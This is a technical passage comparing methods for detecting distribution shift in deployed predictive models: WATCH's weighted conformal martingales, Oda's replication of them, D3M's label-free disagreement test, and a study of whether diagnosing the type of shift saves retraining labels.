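WATCH, a system by Prinster and colleagues, allows the inputs to change as long as the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Like other conformal tests, it ranks each new score among reference scores, but it gives more weight to the kinds of reference rows that have become more common in the new data.

Suppose the share of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 40%, and their loans are harder to predict. Of 100 reference scores, 20 belong to self-employed applicants, and 10 of those are higher than today's score. Only 4 of the other 80 are higher, so the ordinary p-value is 14/100 = 0.14. WATCH gives self-employed applicants' scores a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and the others 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which raises the p-value to (10 × 2 + 4 × 0.75)/100 = 0.23. This is correct because 23% of applicants in the new mix would have a higher score. The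 larger share of self-employed applicants therefore no longer makes the scores look unusual.

In practice, WATCH has to learn the weights. A separate martingale monitors only the inputs. When it crosses a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and derives the weights from it. WATCH then computes the main martingale from the weighted p-values. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to work.

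Ville's inequality also limits WATCH's false alarms, but WATCH's null hypothesis includes the weights being correct. If the classifier estimates them badly, WATCH can raise an alarm after a harmless shift without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee also requires that, given the set of past observations, their order does not help predict the next one. Versions of the paper before the fifth left out this condition. Without it, successive p-values can depend on each other, as a counterexample with three observations shows. Independent rows meet the condition even if the inputs shift, but autocorrelated rows generally do not.

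Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a survey of medical expenses, with a shift in the inputs after 500 of 3,000 rows. The model's 90% prediction intervals became more reliable after the shift, but a standard conformal martingale still raised alarms, while WATCH did not. With corrupted images, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness but did for a severe one. The published curves average 200 runs for the survey and only five for the images, so they don't show how often a single run raises a false alarm.

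They also measured detection delays after the relation between inputs and labels had changed, with a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm:

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, no tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 rows | 537 rows |
| Bike rentals | 190 rows | 603 rows |
| Superconductors | 173 rows | 803 rows |

When both methods were instead set to a target ARL of 20,000 rows, the gap narrowed to 102 against 111, 156 against 154, and 143 against 193. The large advantage in the table therefore depends on the kind of false-alarm limit. The two methods also test different hypotheses, so WATCH can raise an alarm when the relation changes in a way that makes predictions more accurate, while a test for a rise in loss would not count that change as harmful.

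Oda's version of WATCH in *What Changed?* raised false alarms too often for bad luck to be a likely explanation. It reached the highest threshold tried, 10,000, on two of five unchanged streams of 20,000 rows. Based on simulations by Vovk and colleagues, a CUSUM-type score with correct p-values would do so on less than 1% of such streams. Oda attributes the false alarms to the estimated weights. At the setting chosen on other unchanged streams, this version also missed three of the five subtle drifts in the SEA streams and detected the other two after 821 and 5,506 rows.

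However, WATCH needed only 34 to 51 rows to detect strong drift, while Oda's own detector needed at least 500. Oda rebuilt WATCH from its released code and tested it on a few streams, under a protocol designed for a competing detector. The protocol also gives no credit for adapting to mild shifts, which is much of WATCH's purpose. The result is a good reason to test the weights on unchanged data before relying on the guarantee, but not enough to reject the method.

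### Estimating failure without labels

Every test of a model's losses needs labels, which the lender gets years late. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, a method that doesn't need them. It checks for inputs on which other plausible models would disagree with the deployed one. Models that fit the training data well tend to agree where those data were plentiful, so disagreement suggests that the deployed model is extrapolating.

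D3M trains the model with a last layer that represents many possible classifiers instead of one. It then draws a batch from held-out data, samples many classifiers, and records the highest share of rows on which any one of them disagrees with the deployed model. It repeats this to build a null distribution. D3M raises an alarm when the same statistic for a new batch falls in the top 5% of that distribution, or another share α that the user chooses.

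Nguyen and colleagues prove that, given enough training data, the false-alarm rate under harmless shifts is at most slightly above α. The proof covers an idealised version of D3M that searches through all suitable classifiers, whereas D3M itself only samples some. It also assumes that there are two classes and that only the inputs change, not the rule that labels them. A shift counts as harmless if no suitable classifier disagrees with the model more often than before. The model may still be right where other classifiers disagree with it, and an alarm there would be useless to the lender.

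D3M also cannot reliably detect one kind of harmful shift, however large the batch. If the suitable classifiers already disagree with the model at least as much on the old data as they can on the new data, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate. Like every monitor that uses only inputs, D3M misses changes in the labelling rule.

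The experiments support the method only in part. D3M was trained on hospital admission records from before 2018 and then monitored later half-years, in which performance hardly fell, and it raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. On heart-disease data from different hospitals, where the shift was harmful, it detected 69% of shifts with batches of 50 at α = 10%. The standard deviation across ten training runs was 33 points, so some runs produced a much weaker monitor than others. Detectron, an earlier method, detected 82% with a standard deviation of 4 points, but it needs the training data and extra training during deployment. A team that uses D3M should measure the power of its own trained monitor on a known harmful shift.

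### What a diagnosis is worth

Oda tested whether it helps to know what kind of change has happened. The detector in *What Changed?* trains two classifiers to tell old rows from recent ones, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and labels. If the labels improve the classification, the relation between inputs and labels has changed, and the system retrains on 2,000 labelled rows. If only the inputs have changed, it keeps the model. If the old and new inputs barely overlap, it collects more data, because nobody can tell from the existing data whether the relation has changed.

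The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, with the last two columns for a stream in which only the inputs changed:

| Policy | SEA | STAGGER | Input shift only | Retraining labels, input shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.867 | 0.604 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Retrain after every alarm | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 2,000 |
| Retrain only if the relation changed | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0 |

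On the two streams where the relation changed, the diagnosis did not reduce accuracy. After the pure input shift, always retraining raised accuracy by 0.002. At the price per label that Lamaakal and colleagues assumed, the 2,000 labels it used cost 100 units, more than the price of eight retrains.

Oda built the input shift so that the labelling rule stayed the same and the model remained about as accurate as a retrained one. Other input shifts can make it unsafe to keep the model. For example, if the lender's applicants become much younger than those in the training data, the model may predict badly for them even though the relation between age and default is unchanged.

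The zero in the last column counts only retraining labels. The detector also needs labels for recent rows to test whether the relation has changed. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 rows, detecting such a change took 2,300 rows instead of 1,300, while the detection of input shifts was unaffected. The lender could therefore learn within days that its applicants had changed, but it would take years to learn whether they repaid differently.
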